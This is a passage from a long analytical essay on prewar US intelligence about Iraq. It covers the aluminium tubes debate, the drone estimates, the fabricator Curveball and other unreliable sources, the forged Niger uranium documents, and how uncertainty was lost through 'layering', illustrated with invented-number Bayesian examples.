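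On 10 April 2001, the CIA told senior officials that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". The Energy Department replied the next day with a more detailed paper. It thought a conventional weapon more likely but admitted that it had found none that fitted the tubes exactly. A month later it had found one, the Nasser 81, an 81-millimetre rocket that Iraq had been making from tubes of this kind since the 1980s. Iraq had copied the Medusa, an Italian rocket fired from aircraft, and adapted it for launching from the ground. According to an Energy Department note, Iraq had declared a stock of more than 65,000 such tubes to the United Nations in 1996.

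The CIA and the DIA nevertheless held that the new tubes were for centrifuges. The Army's NGIC supported them, as did two other agencies at the meeting that settled the estimate's text. The Energy Department and the State Department's INR thought the tubes were for rockets, and the IAEA came to agree with them. British intelligence noted that it had no definite evidence connecting the tubes to a nuclear programme.

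CIA analysts had some grounds for arguing that Iraq would build a centrifuge it could manage rather than the best one. Iraq's most advanced centrifuges before 1991 had depended on German engineers and imported carbon-fibre rotors. The only centrifuges it had built largely by itself were an older type with aluminium rotors. Iraq had also had some success with outdated enrichment methods before the Gulf War.

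### Comparing the tubes with known designs

The CIA claimed in July 2001 that the tubes' dimensions matched those of a centrifuge that the engineer Gernot Zippe had described around 1960. It also pointed to similarities with an earlier design by the American physicist Jesse Beams. The Senate committee set out the measurements that analysts could have compared at the time:

| | Inner diameter | Wall thickness | Length | Material |
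|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes Iraq sought in 2001 | 74.4 mm | 3.3 mm | 900 mm | 7075-T6 aluminium |
| Tubes Iraq declared for rockets in 1996 | 74.4 mm | 3.3 mm | 900 mm | 7075-T6 aluminium |
| Closest Zippe rotor | 74.2 mm | 1 mm | 332 mm | A different aluminium alloy |
| Beams rotor | 69.85 mm | 3.175 mm | About 900 mm | Duralumin, another aluminium alloy |
| Iraq's own early rotor | 84 mm | 6 mm | 651 mm | Duralumin |

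The tubes resembled Zippe's rotor in diameter and Beams's in length and wall thickness, but they did not match either design as a whole. They matched rocket tubes in every measurement. Analysts who can combine features from different designs will find a resemblance in many tubes that have nothing to do with uranium. When the Energy Department's analysts asked which design Iraq meant to build, the CIA's centrifuge specialist replied that the Iraqis were "tricky" and that the CIA could not speculate.

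In a chart included in the estimate, the CIA listed the wall of Zippe's rotor as up to 2.8 millimetres thick and left out the rocket tubes. The Energy Department's analysts had contacted Zippe, who told them that his rotor walls had never been thicker than 1 millimetre.

One Energy Department analyst's first reaction was that, if Iraq really meant to make centrifuges from these tubes, "we should just give them the tubes". Walls three times too thick would have roughly tripled the rotor's weight, and Iraq would have had to redesign the parts that supported it. Iraq could have machined the tubes thinner, but that would have removed the surfaces it had asked its suppliers to make so precisely. The diameter was also a problem, because a machine with an 81-millimetre rotor could separate only a fifth to a quarter as much uranium as the carbon-fibre machine Iraq had tested before the Gulf War.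 By the WMD Commission's account, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker machines to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. Only Russia and a European consortium were known to operate that many.

The number of tubes gave little support to either side. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003), a research group that studies nuclear proliferation, reported that the CIA had inferred from the size of the order that the tubes were meant for a plant with tens of thousands of centrifuges. The Energy Department thought 60,000 tubes were far more than a centrifuge programme needed. NGIC thought they were too few for rockets, since an army at war could fire that many in less than a week. But Iraq was making only about 10,000 rockets a year, so the order would have lasted six years.

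A centrifuge programme would also have needed thousands of end caps and bearings, and the Senate committee saw no report that Iraq was trying to buy them. Iraq might have hidden those purchases better than it hid the tubes. But it had approached many suppliers for the tubes and haggled over the price, and the Energy Department considered this more typical of an ordinary military purchase than of a secret nuclear one.

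### Tolerances, coating and price

The CIA's strongest technical argument was that Iraq had asked for tighter tolerances (smaller allowed deviations from the stated measurements) than rocket makers usually do. Pentagon engineers who designed rockets agreed, telling Senate staff that the tubes were "excessively tightly toleranced" for that use. But they also said the tubes would make perfectly good rockets, and that an inexperienced engineer would tend to ask for more precision than necessary. The Energy Department said asking for too much precision was common among people copying someone else's equipment.

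In August 2001 the Energy Department calculated that several of the same tolerances were two to five times looser than a centrifuge rotor would require. The CIA treated the tubes' unusual precision as a sign of a nuclear purpose, but Iraq had asked for more precision than a rocket needed and less than a centrifuge needed. This is more consistent with a rocket maker setting needlessly strict specifications than with a centrifuge program.

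The other arguments were weaker:

- **Alloy.** In the estimate, the agencies wrote that 7075-T6 cost considerably more than other suitable materials. The Pentagon's engineers called this "not correct at all", since rocket makers around the world choose the alloy because it is cheap and easy to work.
- **Price.** Iraq had agreed to pay up to $17.50 a tube, which the agencies took as a sign of a project of national importance. An American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for similar tubes without the tight tolerances.
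- **Coating.** CIA and DIA analysts said that Iraqi officials seemed to think a rotor needed anodising, even though it does not. The Energy Department replied that bare aluminium resists the gas well, and Zippe said that he had not anodised his rotors. Iraq had a simpler reason to want the coating, because thousands of its older rocket tubes had corroded outdoors.
- **Pressure tests.** Iraq had tested tubes under internal pressure. The CIA thought this imitated the stress on a spinning rotor, but it is a normal test for rocket casings and not a known one for rotors.

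The secrecy of the purchase did not show which use Iraq intended. UN rules prohibited Iraq from importing such tubes for any purpose, so it would have had to conceal the purchase by using intermediaries either way. CIA analysts who followed Iraqi trade said that Iraq used front companies even for everyday goods it could have bought openly.

### The mistake by the Army's rocket experts

NGIC gave the CIA's case much of its authority. The Energy Department had expertise in centrifuges, but NGIC was the government's expert on rockets. It judged the tubes "highly unlikely" to be for rocket casings because it thought the walls were too thick, the alloy unusual and the tolerances excessive. This judgment made the CIA's analysts more confident.

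The tubes' walls were exactly as thick as those of the Nasser 81, the rocket Iraq was already making. NGIC's two main rocket analysts told the WMD Commission that they had not known the Nasser 81's dimensions, had no access to the IAEA's information and had not received the Energy Department's papers, which gave the figures in August 2001. According to the Commission, NGIC also did not know the tolerances of the Nasser 81, the Medusa or comparable American rockets. The Senate committee gives a somewhat different account, in which NGIC did compare the tubes with one American rocket made of the same alloy. If so, NGIC should at least have learned that the alloy was not unusual. It later conceded in writing that lightweight rockets typically use that alloy.

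In early September 2002, a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa rocket's specifications. The CIA turned the idea down because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. The Commission considered this an example of closing off an inquiry too soon. The CIA's centrifuge specialist, however, told Senate staff that he had twice tried to get information about the rocket from a foreign government and received none. The agency did not obtain the specifications until well after the invasion.

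NGIC's error also influenced a team of contractors who seemed to be giving a second opinion. On 16 September 2002 the CIA gave the team a stack of material that included NGIC's analysis. The contractors did not consult the Energy Department, and they reported the next day that the tubes suited centrifuges and seemed wrong for rockets, citing NGIC in support. Policymakers could now hear the same conclusion from the CIA, the Army's experts and outside engineers, but on rockets all three opinions rested largely on NGIC's analysis.

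Other CIA contractors spun the tubes to see whether they could withstand centrifuge speeds. The CIA reported in January 2003 that four of five tests had failed or stopped early, and that in the fifth a tube had run at 90,000 revolutions a minute for two hours. After the Energy Department asked questions, the agency issued a correction in May, after the war had begun. There had been 31 tests, and only one tube had reached that speed without visible damage, running for 65 minutes. Others deformed at speeds only slightly higher, and the Energy Department wanted a margin of about 20 per cent for a machine that must run continuously for years.

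The CIA planned the tests without the Energy Department. The CIA's centrifuge specialist explained to Senate staff, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove." Even a perfect result would have added little, because every agency had already accepted from basic calculations that well-made tubes of this alloy could spin fast enough.

### "Could be used" and "is best explained by"

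All the agencies agreed that Iraq could modify the tubes into centrifuge rotors. According to the WMD Commission, this agreement led many analysts at the CIA and the DIA to think that they had found the evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They had moved from "these tubes could be used in a centrifuge" to "a centrifuge is the best explanation for these tubes". The second claim also depends on how likely a rocket programme would be to order the same tubes.

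Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst who has not yet seen the specifications thinks an order for tubes is equally likely to be for centrifuges or rockets. Suppose also that one in ten centrifuge programmes would order tubes like these, since most would want thinner walls or a larger diameter, and that half of all rocket programmes would. The likelihood ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.5, or 0.2, so the odds in favour of centrifuges fall from 1:1 to 0.2:1, or a probability of about 17 per cent. An analyst who started 80 per cent sure of centrifuges should drop to about 44 per cent.

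Whether Iraq had a centrifuge programme at all was a separate question, because a country can have both programmes, and Iraq certainly had the rocket programme. If the same numbers apply and each programme decides on its orders independently, a country with only rockets has a 50 per cent chance of ordering such tubes. A country with both programmes has a 55 per cent chance, because the centrifuge programme would order them in a tenth of the cases where the rocket programme did not. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, which raises an even chance of a secret centrifuge programme to only 52 per cent. With numbers like these, the order is almost worthless as evidence of rebuilding, even though the tubes could still be for centrifuges.

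The Energy Department could therefore consistently reject the argument about the tubes and still believe that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. But it had little other evidence for this belief. It relied on the estimate's other signs of rebuilding, such as the attempts to buy magnets, and on reports of a uranium deal with Niger that later proved to rest on forged documents. The magnets were probably for missiles. The agencies had also written that many staff at the planned magnet factory came from Iraq's old centrifuge programme, but those staff had worked on a different method of enrichment that used large magnets.

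The WMD Commission called the Energy Department's position flawed. A department analyst denied that there had been political pressure, but admitted to the Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program. The agreement between the agencies was also weaker than it looked, because each side doubted important evidence that the other used. The CIA and the DIA relied mainly on the tubes and gave the uranium reports little weight, while the Energy Department dismissed the tubes and relied partly on the uranium reports.

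### The rockets as a "cover story"

The inspectors who returned to Iraq in late 2002 made the tubes one of their main subjects of investigation. They found 13,000 finished rockets at the Nasser factory, all made from the older tubes. Iraqi engineers told them that usable tubes would run out within 12 to 18 months. The IAEA also obtained records of how the tolerances had changed. Each change had gone to the minister for approval, and a matching request had then gone to suppliers.

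The CIA was not persuaded that the tubes were for rockets. In January 2003 it described the rockets as "Baghdad's cover story" for buying the tubes, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006). NGIC thought the cover story was a poor one. The CIA also produced a checklist of eight features of the tubes, and judged that all eight suited a centrifuge and only two suited a rocket.

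Iraq's word alone should have counted for little, since Iraqi officials would have said the tubes were for rockets whether or not it was true. But Iraq already had 160,000 of these tubes in 1989, had declared its remaining stock in 1996, and had built thousands of real rockets from them. If this was a cover story, Iraq had begun preparing it at least twelve years before the order. A more plausible suspicion is that Iraq was using a real rocket programme to hide the diversion of some tubes. Analysts could have tested this by looking for purchases of other centrifuge parts, or for changes to the tubes that made sense only for a rotor. The IAEA found records that allowed the second test, and they supported the rocket explanation.

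### Findings after the invasion

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes and found no sign of a programme to design a centrifuge around them. Mahdi Al 'Ubaydi, who had led Iraq's centrifuge work before 1991, told the investigators that nobody in the country could have redesigned a centrifuge for an 81-millimetre aluminium rotor. He had reason to deny a nuclear programme, but he had also revealed that he had kept centrifuge parts and documents hidden at his home for years, so he was not denying everything.

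The investigators also learned why the tolerances were so tight. The rockets scattered badly, and in 2000 the head of Iraq's military industries, Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, had set up a committee to make them more accurate. It decided that the finished tubes could differ in mass by only 30 grams either way, where an earlier drawing had allowed 150. Some members said that they had tightened specifications mainly to look effective, without studying why the rockets missed. The engineer in charge of production also asked suppliers for more precision than he needed, because he feared that he would have to pay for rejected parts or go to prison. The wax paper and the coating followed from a university study of why tubes from Germany had corroded when stacked outdoors in contact with one another.

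The Survey Group admitted that some facts did not fit the rocket explanation well. Older Iraqi drawings had allowed looser tolerances. When imports failed, Iraq began making its own tubes in 2002, to a lower standard and without the careful packing. The army approved the looser design in January 2003 after successful test flights, yet Iraq was still negotiating with a Syrian company for high-precision tubes when the war began. A foreign intelligence service also reported that someone had asked a supplier about 84-millimetre tubes, which would not have fitted the rocket launcher. The investigators could not clearly connect that inquiry with Iraq.

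The local tubes are good evidence that the rockets did not need such precision. They are much weaker evidence that the imported tubes were for something else, because the committee's records and the engineers' fears explain why the rocket programme asked for more precision than it needed. Iraq also already owned 500 tons of solid aluminium shafts, 120 millimetres across, which it was using to make rockets even though it could have made them into wider tubes better suited to centrifuges.

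### The drones

The agencies also disagreed about Iraq's small unmanned aircraft, which most of them thought were probably for spreading biological agents. Iraq had tried to buy mapping software that covered only the United States. In the October 2002 estimate, the agencies wrote that this "strongly suggests" that Iraq was looking into using the drones against American targets.

Air Force intelligence argued in its dissent that the new drone's small size meant Iraq had most likely built it for reconnaissance, though it accepted that any such aircraft could carry a chemical or biological agent. Armies commonly use small drones to find targets and watch the enemy, so Iraq would have had good reason to develop them even if it had no biological weapons for them to carry.

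The software was potentially better evidence than the aircraft, because a drone that flies over Iraq has no use for maps of America. But its value as evidence depended on whether the buyer had chosen those maps. A buyer who wanted flight-planning software and accepted whatever maps came with it would have left the same record as one planning an attack. To draw a strong conclusion about Iraq's intentions, analysts needed to know what the buyer had asked for and what else the seller had offered.

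The agencies changed their judgment about the drones in a new estimate in January 2003. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, this was unusual, because most of the agencies' judgments about Iraq's weapons stayed the same until the invasion. The Survey Group's findings on the drones later supported the Air Force's dissent.

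## Curveball and the other unreliable sources

Analysts could measure the aluminium tubes, but their evidence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants was almost entirely the testimony of one man, codenamed Curveball. US intelligence did not interview him until March 2004, a year after the invasion.

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer, flew to Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* (2005), he first told immigration officials that he had embezzled government money and faced prison at home. After they sent him to a refugee centre near Nuremberg, he told Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, that he had led a team equipping trucks to brew biological agents. BND officers were used to exaggeration from Iraqi refugees, several hundred of whom arrived each month. But they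 assigned al-Janabi two case officers and a team of scientists, who questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001. US intelligence gave him the code name Curveball.

Curveball said that Iraq had started the project in 1995 to evade UN inspectors and had built seven mobile plants, one of which had begun production in 1997. He claimed to have helped assemble one at Djerf al-Naddaf, a cluster of warehouses near Baghdad, and said that an accident there in 1998 had killed 12 people.

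The story matched an old suspicion. UN inspectors had looked for mobile plants in the early 1990s, and in 1994 they stopped ice-cream trucks in Baghdad and found that they were carrying ice cream. Handwritten Iraqi notes that came to light in late 1995 mentioned a mobile fermentation capability. An analyst at the State Department's INR told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that American specialists already thought biological programmes worldwide were moving towards small, mobile facilities, which gave them "a built-in bias" towards such a report. The same suspicion meant that an asylum seeker could benefit from talking about mobile plants.

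The BND usually questioned Curveball in Arabic through a translator, though he sometimes spoke English and later some German. It wrote summaries in German, which a DIA team in Munich translated into English and summarised again. The DIA's Defense HUMINT Service, which collects reports from human sources, then sent about 100 reports to other agencies. Details got lost on the way. Lord Butler, who headed the British inquiry, told the Los Angeles Times that incomplete BND reports had led the British to assume the trucks could make weapons-grade agent, when Curveball had described only a liquid slurry unsuitable for warheads.

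It is still unclear exactly what Curveball claimed to have seen. BND officials told the newspaper that he had never claimed to have made biological agent or seen anyone make it, that he had visited only one of the sites, and that he knew of the accident only from rumours. The WMD Commission wrote that he had claimed to be present at the accident. The Germans had an obvious motive to distance themselves from the story after the war, but they have some American support. In December 2003 the DIA officer chiefly responsible for the reports wrote that Curveball had never claimed that his project was used to make biological agents. The DIA withdrew this statement a month later, and the officer said he had misread some reports in his haste.

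### Who was supposed to check him

Source validation means checking that a human source had the access he claims, is reliable and is not controlled by someone else. The WMD Commission divides this work between analysts and collectors, the officers who obtain the information. Analysts can judge whether an account is consistent, technically plausible and in keeping with the source's supposed job. Collectors have to establish who the source is, what he wants and whether a hostile service is using him.

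Defense HUMINT did not try to validate Curveball as a source. Its officials told the Commission that they were only a "conduit" for his information, and that if analysts believed the information, the source was valid. The BND's refusal to let Americans meet him made validation harder but did not excuse the failure to try, since the CIA's Directorate of Operations, which runs its spies, routinely assesses sources it cannot meet. When one of the directorate's officers raised the lack of vetting in February 2003, a Defense HUMINT division chief wrote to a subordinate that he was "shocked" by the suggestion that Curveball might be unreliable. The subordinate's reply, which accidentally went to the CIA as well, complained that the CIA was "up to their old tricks".

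Analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's weapons centre, examined the reports and found the technical descriptions convincing. The idea that Iraq had made its plants mobile to escape inspection also seemed logical to them. Richard Kerr, a former CIA deputy director who reviewed the agency's prewar work, defended this approach in the Deseret News. He said that when an analyst cannot question a source, the basic tests are whether the story makes sense and whether the source could have been in the right place at the right time, and he thought Curveball had passed both.

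These tests are useful for rejecting bad liars, but much less useful for distinguishing an honest engineer from a dishonest one who has guessed what his questioners suspect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of honest engineers and 60 per cent of dishonest ones would give an account that analysts found plausible. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a plausible account raises the probability that an engineer is honest from 50 per cent to only 60 per cent. Evidence about where Curveball was working in 1998 would have been far more informative.

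Validation had become circular. The collectors left it to the analysts to judge Curveball's credibility. The analysts did so largely by how well his story fitted what they already believed, and the story then strengthened that belief.

### Warnings before the October 2002 estimate

The CIA received several warnings about Curveball before the agencies wrote the estimate:

| Date | Warning | How analysts treated it |
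|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | A Defense Department specialist working with the CIA met Curveball to test whether he had been exposed to a biological agent. The result was inconclusive. Curveball spoke excellent English, though the BND had said he spoke none, and he appeared to have a bad hangover. | WINPAC analysts knew of the concern about his drinking but still found his information credible. |
| Early 2001 | The BND said he was "out of control" and that it could not find him. | They took this as a sign of instability more than of dishonesty. |
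| 2001 | Two foreign services noted that images showed a wall across the path the trailers were supposed to use. | They set the images aside and suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. |
| April 2002 | A second foreign service that received his reports found inconsistencies in them and said some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. | They gave more weight to his technical detail, supporting documents, the feasibility of his designs and another source. |

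The warnings about his behaviour had innocent explanations, since an honest defector can also drink too much and quarrel with his handlers. BND officials also denied that he had a drinking problem. The second foreign service, which the Los Angeles Times identified as Britain's MI6, was still inclined to believe much of what he said.

The wall was a more serious problem because it contradicted Curveball's story. According to the Los Angeles Times, it appeared in satellite photographs from 1997, when he claimed to be working at the site. Analysts could have checked whether it was temporary by looking at pictures taken on other dates. On 8 February 2003, UN inspectors confirmed that a solid wall about six feet high surrounded most of the warehouse, and they found no garage doors where he had said the trucks drove in and out. Samples from the building showed no trace of biological agents. A month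 later, less than two weeks before the invasion, the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that searches had found no evidence of mobile plants.

The CIA did not share its messages about Curveball's conduct with other agencies, so their analysts could not weigh all the warnings. The INR specialist, for example, told Senate staff that he had not known of the concern about Curveball's drinking. Agreement between the agencies was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, because some of the people who accepted the story had not seen the reasons to doubt it.

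### Three sources who seemed to confirm the story

In the October 2002 estimate, the agencies attributed their judgment about mobile plants to multiple sources. Besides Curveball, there were three sources, and each had supplied one report on the subject.

Besides Curveball, another Iraqi asylum seeker proved unreliable. In June 2001 he described biological weapons facilities mounted on trailers at an armaments factory. Analysts could not find the trailers in satellite images and assumed that Iraq was hiding them when satellites passed over. In October 2003 he contradicted his earlier account. The DIA did not explain the change, and it had still not recalled or corrected the original report when the WMD Commission published its findings in 2005.

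Another source came to the DIA in February 2002 through the Iraqi National Congress (INC), an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam. He said Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories, but he described research rather than production and did not know what the research was. The DIA officer who questioned him thought someone had coached him. The DIA nevertheless described him as reliable in the report it sent out, and mentioned that he had passed a polygraph test. In May 2002 the DIA issued a notice that he was a fabricator, but it neither recalled the report nor attached the notice to it, so analysts had to remember the warning and recognise that it applied. They were using his information again by July, and it went into the October estimate and Powell's speech to the UN. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to prepare the speech, but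 did not realise that the material came from this man.

The third source reported mobile fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. The Commission published little else about him. It judged all three sources problematic, and the Los Angeles Times called them all frauds.

Even if each source had deserved some trust, their combined value would have depended on whether they were independent. Sources are independent if, once an analyst knows whether the plants exist, one source's report gives no further clue to what the next will say. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an analyst begins with even odds and gives each source a likelihood ratio of 3:

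| Three sources who report mobile plants | Calculation | Belief that the plants exist |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1 | 96% |
| They all repeat one story | 1 × 3 = 3 to 1 | 75% |

Curveball's 100 reports all depended on one man's honesty. The WMD Commission's chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, warns that a steady stream of reports can look like confirmation even when they all come from the same source.

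Sources can also share an error without repeating each other. The CIA found no evidence that the INC had directed Curveball. But a former DIA official who had questioned about 50 Iraqi émigrés in Germany told the Los Angeles Times that they were "adept at feeding us what we wanted to hear". If interviewers keep asking about mobile plants, several people who have never met may invent similar accounts of them. If that lowered the likelihood ratio of each report to 1.2, three reports would raise a probability of 50 per cent to only 63 per cent, while a single report with a ratio of 3 would raise it to 75 per cent.

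The intelligence services also reassured each other. BND officials said their American colleagues had repeatedly told them that three or four sources supported Curveball. CIA officials cited a 2001 meeting at which the participating foreign services had judged his core reporting reliable. One BND official who watched Powell's speech assumed that the Americans must have a great deal of other evidence.

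### The dispute inside the CIA

In the autumn of 2002 the head of the Directorate of Operations, James Pavitt, wanted to try again to get access to Curveball. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the directorate's European division, had lunch with the BND's representative in Washington. By Drumheller's account, the representative told him that Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that the BND would officially deny this to avoid embarrassment. Drumheller passed the warning on but did not think it very important, because he assumed the agencies had much other evidence.

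*The CURVEBALL Affair* (Prados, 2007) gives the competing version from the memoir of George Tenet, then Director of Central Intelligence. Tenet wrote that the BND representative later denied using the word "fabricator" and said he had warned only that Curveball was a single source whose information nobody could verify. Even that milder warning should have ruled out high confidence.

On 19 December an assistant to Tenet's deputy, John McLaughlin, called a meeting to settle how far the CIA could trust Curveball. Margaret Henoch, a manager in Drumheller's division, argued the agency should not rely on him. She said nobody had vetted him, his stories had improved over time, and he had become less helpful once Germany let him stay. WINPAC's biological weapons analyst replied that Curveball's information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. According to the Los Angeles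 Times, when the analyst said she had confirmed many details on the internet, the operations manager retorted that Curveball had got them there too.

The assistant relied on the analyst, whom he regarded as the "master" of the case. His summary began with the reasons to believe Curveball but also mentioned legitimate questions about Curveball's truthfulness and a sign that the BND might be losing confidence in him. Henoch said that she then took her doubts to Pavitt, who headed the directorate with the expertise to validate human sources, and that he told her analysts should make the judgment. Pavitt did not remember the conversation but said he would have agreed with that view.

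The BND again refused access to Curveball on 20 December but allowed the United States to use the information publicly if it protected the source. On 27 January 2003 the CIA's station in Germany warned headquarters that nobody had been able to verify his reporting, and that using it on such an important subject needed "the most serious consideration".

Accounts of the next few days conflict. Drumheller said that he struck Curveball's material from a draft of Powell's speech and told McLaughlin in person that the source might be a fabricator. He recalled McLaughlin answering, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." McLaughlin said he did not remember such a meeting, and his official calendar listed none. He also said he would never have let the material through after such a warning. Drumheller said he also told Tenet by telephone the night before the speech that the German reporting had problems.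 Tenet confirmed the call but denied discussing Curveball.

Neither Henoch nor Pavitt was present for the conversation with McLaughlin, but both remembered Drumheller describing it around that time, which makes it less likely that he invented it later. E-mails and cables are firmer evidence, and they show that doubts had reached McLaughlin's assistant. The WMD Commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard about the doubts in some form, but less sure that he had heard the full case. It noticed that the criticism became milder when people wrote it down and as it moved up the hierarchy. The Commission found no evidence that anyone had warned Powell.

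On 4 February the specialist who had met Curveball in 2000 read a draft of Powell's speech and e-mailed his concerns to a superior. According to the Los Angeles Times, the superior answered that the war would happen "regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say". Powell presented the claim about the mobile plants to the Security Council the next day.

### The trailers, the recall and the confession

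Coalition forces found two trailers carrying laboratory equipment in April and May 2003. When the BND showed Curveball photographs, he recognised parts similar to those he had described, so the trailers and his story seemed to corroborate each other. The CIA and the DIA quickly published a paper calling the trailers probable biological weapons plants and dismissing the Iraqi explanation, that they generated hydrogen, as a "cover story". INR objected within days. In a classified review ordered by the DIA, only one of 15 analysts still believed the biological explanation, and that analyst had helped write the original paper. Hamish Killip, a British biological weapons expert with the Survey Group, considered the equipment hopelessly unsuitable for that purpose. The Survey Group eventually accepted the hydrogen explanation.

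Investigators in Iraq also found that Curveball had been a junior trainee at a government engineering centre, not a project manager. The centre had fired him in 1995, the year he claimed its secret programme began. The supposed designers of the mobile plants did not know who he was. Relatives said he had been abroad at the time of the 1998 accident, and travel records later confirmed this.

By the end of October 2003, the WINPAC analysts who had done this work told the head of the Survey Group that Curveball's reporting was "all false". One of them had been among Curveball's strongest supporters. The Los Angeles Times reported that this analyst's office director accused him of "making waves" and that the CIA moved him and a colleague out of the weapons centre. According to the CIA's inspector general, managers delayed a retraction because they wanted the Survey Group to finish and could not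 reconcile their divided analysts. They also hoped to interview Curveball, which the agency had not done before accepting his story, and feared disowning him and then finding that he had been right.

The BND finally let a CIA officer question Curveball in March 2004. He could not explain how trucks had passed through the wall and suggested that the photographs were doctored. In May the CIA formally declared him a fabricator and, with Defense HUMINT, recalled all his reports.

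Curveball did not admit to lying until February 2011, when he told the Guardian that he had made up the trucks and the secret factories (Chulov and Pidd, *Defector admits to WMD lies that triggered Iraq war*, 2011). The Deccan Herald quoted him from the interview as saying he had seen "the chance to fabricate something to topple the regime". He repeated the admission to the BBC in 2012, according to RNZ's *US source admits lying over Iraq's WMDs* (2012). Employment and travel records support his confession that the story was false, but only his own word supports the political motive. The CIA thought he had lied to get asylum. That explanation better fits his change of story at the refugee centre and his declining cooperation once he could stay in Germany, though he may have had both motives.

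### Forged documents about uranium from Niger

The CIA could not easily reach the people and places it needed to check Curveball's story properly. The claim that Iraq had bought uranium from Niger, by contrast, rested on forged documents that an attentive reader could have exposed quickly.

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports about a supposed deal for Iraq to buy uranium from Niger. One contained what the service called the "verbatim text" of a July 2000 agreement for 500 tons. The claim had some plausibility because other reports from 1999 showed that an Iraqi ambassador had planned to visit Niger.

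After Vice President Dick Cheney asked for more information, the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador with contacts in Niger, to make enquiries there in February 2002. Niger's former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no uranium contract with Iraq and would have known if there had been one. He also said that an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations" in 1999, which he took to mean uranium, but that he let the matter drop because of UN sanctions. His account gave some support to the idea that Iraq was interested in uranium, but was evidence against a deal. The CIA noted that Wilson's contacts knew their remarks might reach the US government and might have been trying to influence it.

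The agencies wrote in the October 2002 estimate that Iraq was "vigorously trying to procure" uranium. OnTheIssues' *The Senate Intelligence Committee unanimous report on Iraq* reproduces the senators' finding that this overstated what the agencies knew.

On 9 October, days after the agencies had finished the estimate, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a set of documents about the agreement. The State Department passed them to parts of the CIA, which neither kept copies nor forwarded them to headquarters. INR warned other agencies that month that it seriously doubted the documents were genuine. WINPAC did not obtain copies for several months, and in January 2003 it was still citing the uranium reports to policymakers without mentioning INR's doubts. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the CIA's statements on the subject after the estimate sometimes contradicted each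 other. In his State of the Union address on 28 January, President Bush attributed the claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa to the British government. Nobody in the US intelligence agencies had asked for the claim to be removed.

When the United States gave the documents to the IAEA, its experts immediately recognised them as forgeries. The letterhead and signatures were wrong, officials had incorrect titles, and the text cited an outdated law. One document referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday.

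The CIA examined the documents and agreed. It also concluded that the three original reports were based on the same forgeries, so the documents had never independently confirmed them. It recalled the reports in early April 2003, after the invasion had begun. In June it told Tenet that, without them, it no longer had enough evidence to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium abroad.

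## How uncertainty was lost between the evidence and the policymakers

The CIA could recall the Niger reports once it saw that they came from forgeries, but a conclusion is harder to withdraw because analysts may already have based others on it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence used the term "layering" for basing a new judgment mainly on earlier ones, with little new reporting. The committee accepted that layering is often useful. It misleads when analysts treat the earlier judgment as a fact and stop mentioning its uncertainty, as they did with Iraq's chemical weapons.

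### Where the 500 tons came from

In 1998 UN inspectors could not account for more than 1,500 metric tons of Iraqi precursors, the ingredients of chemical agents, or for over 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas. US agencies used such gaps to estimate what Iraq might still have. In 1999 they thought Iraq had a stockpile of 10 to 100 tons of agent and could make another 200 tons from the missing precursors.

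In October 2002 the intelligence agencies raised their estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile to between 100 and 500 tons, so the old maximum became the new minimum. They explained in a footnote that they based the minimum on "conservative estimates" of Iraq's precursors and production capacity, together with its motives and military needs. The maximum roughly matched what Iraq had held at the time of the Gulf War. No intelligence report pointed to a stockpile of this size. An INR analyst told Senate staff that the agencies had calculated the maximum "very poorly", but that he had not dissented because "up to" 500 tons seemed plausible.

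A gap in the accounts is weak evidence of a hidden stockpile. Iraq might have hidden the missing material, but it might also have destroyed it without keeping records, as it did in 1991, or miscounted it. The agencies made a similar mistake about Scud missiles. Inspectors could not account for two of the 819 Scuds that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union, or for seven that it had built itself. The agencies added an allowance for missing parts and concluded that Iraq might have kept up to a few dozen. The Senate committee still called this judgment reasonable, and noted that the agencies had openly said it was based on accounting gaps, with "no direct evidence". The agencies were less open about how they had reached their judgments about chemical weapons.

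### From a tanker truck to a growing stockpile

Gaps in the accounts could at most point to leftovers from before 1991, and the agencies thought mustard was the only agent that would have lasted long. To claim that Iraq had added much of its stockpile "in the last year", they needed evidence of new production, and they thought satellite pictures supplied it. From March 2002 the pictures showed trucks moving material in and out of ammunition depots. At about 11 sites, analysts saw signs that some of the cargo might be chemical. The most important sign was the "Samarra-type" truck, a distinctive tanker that could decontaminate spills and had regularly accompanied chemical munitions in the late 1980s and the Gulf War. Analysts also noticed what looked like special security, and at one site someone had scraped the topsoil level.

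According to the WMD Commission's reconstruction, analysts reasoned that the trucks indicated chemical weapons, that the number of shipments indicated Iraq had already distributed these weapons to its forces, and that Iraq must therefore have made more of them within the past year. The table also includes the first step, identifying the trucks correctly. Purely for illustration, it gives each step an 80 per cent chance of being right if the earlier ones are.

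| Step | Chance that every step so far is right |
|---|---|
| The tankers are decontamination trucks | 80% |
| Their presence means that chemical weapons are on the move | 64% |
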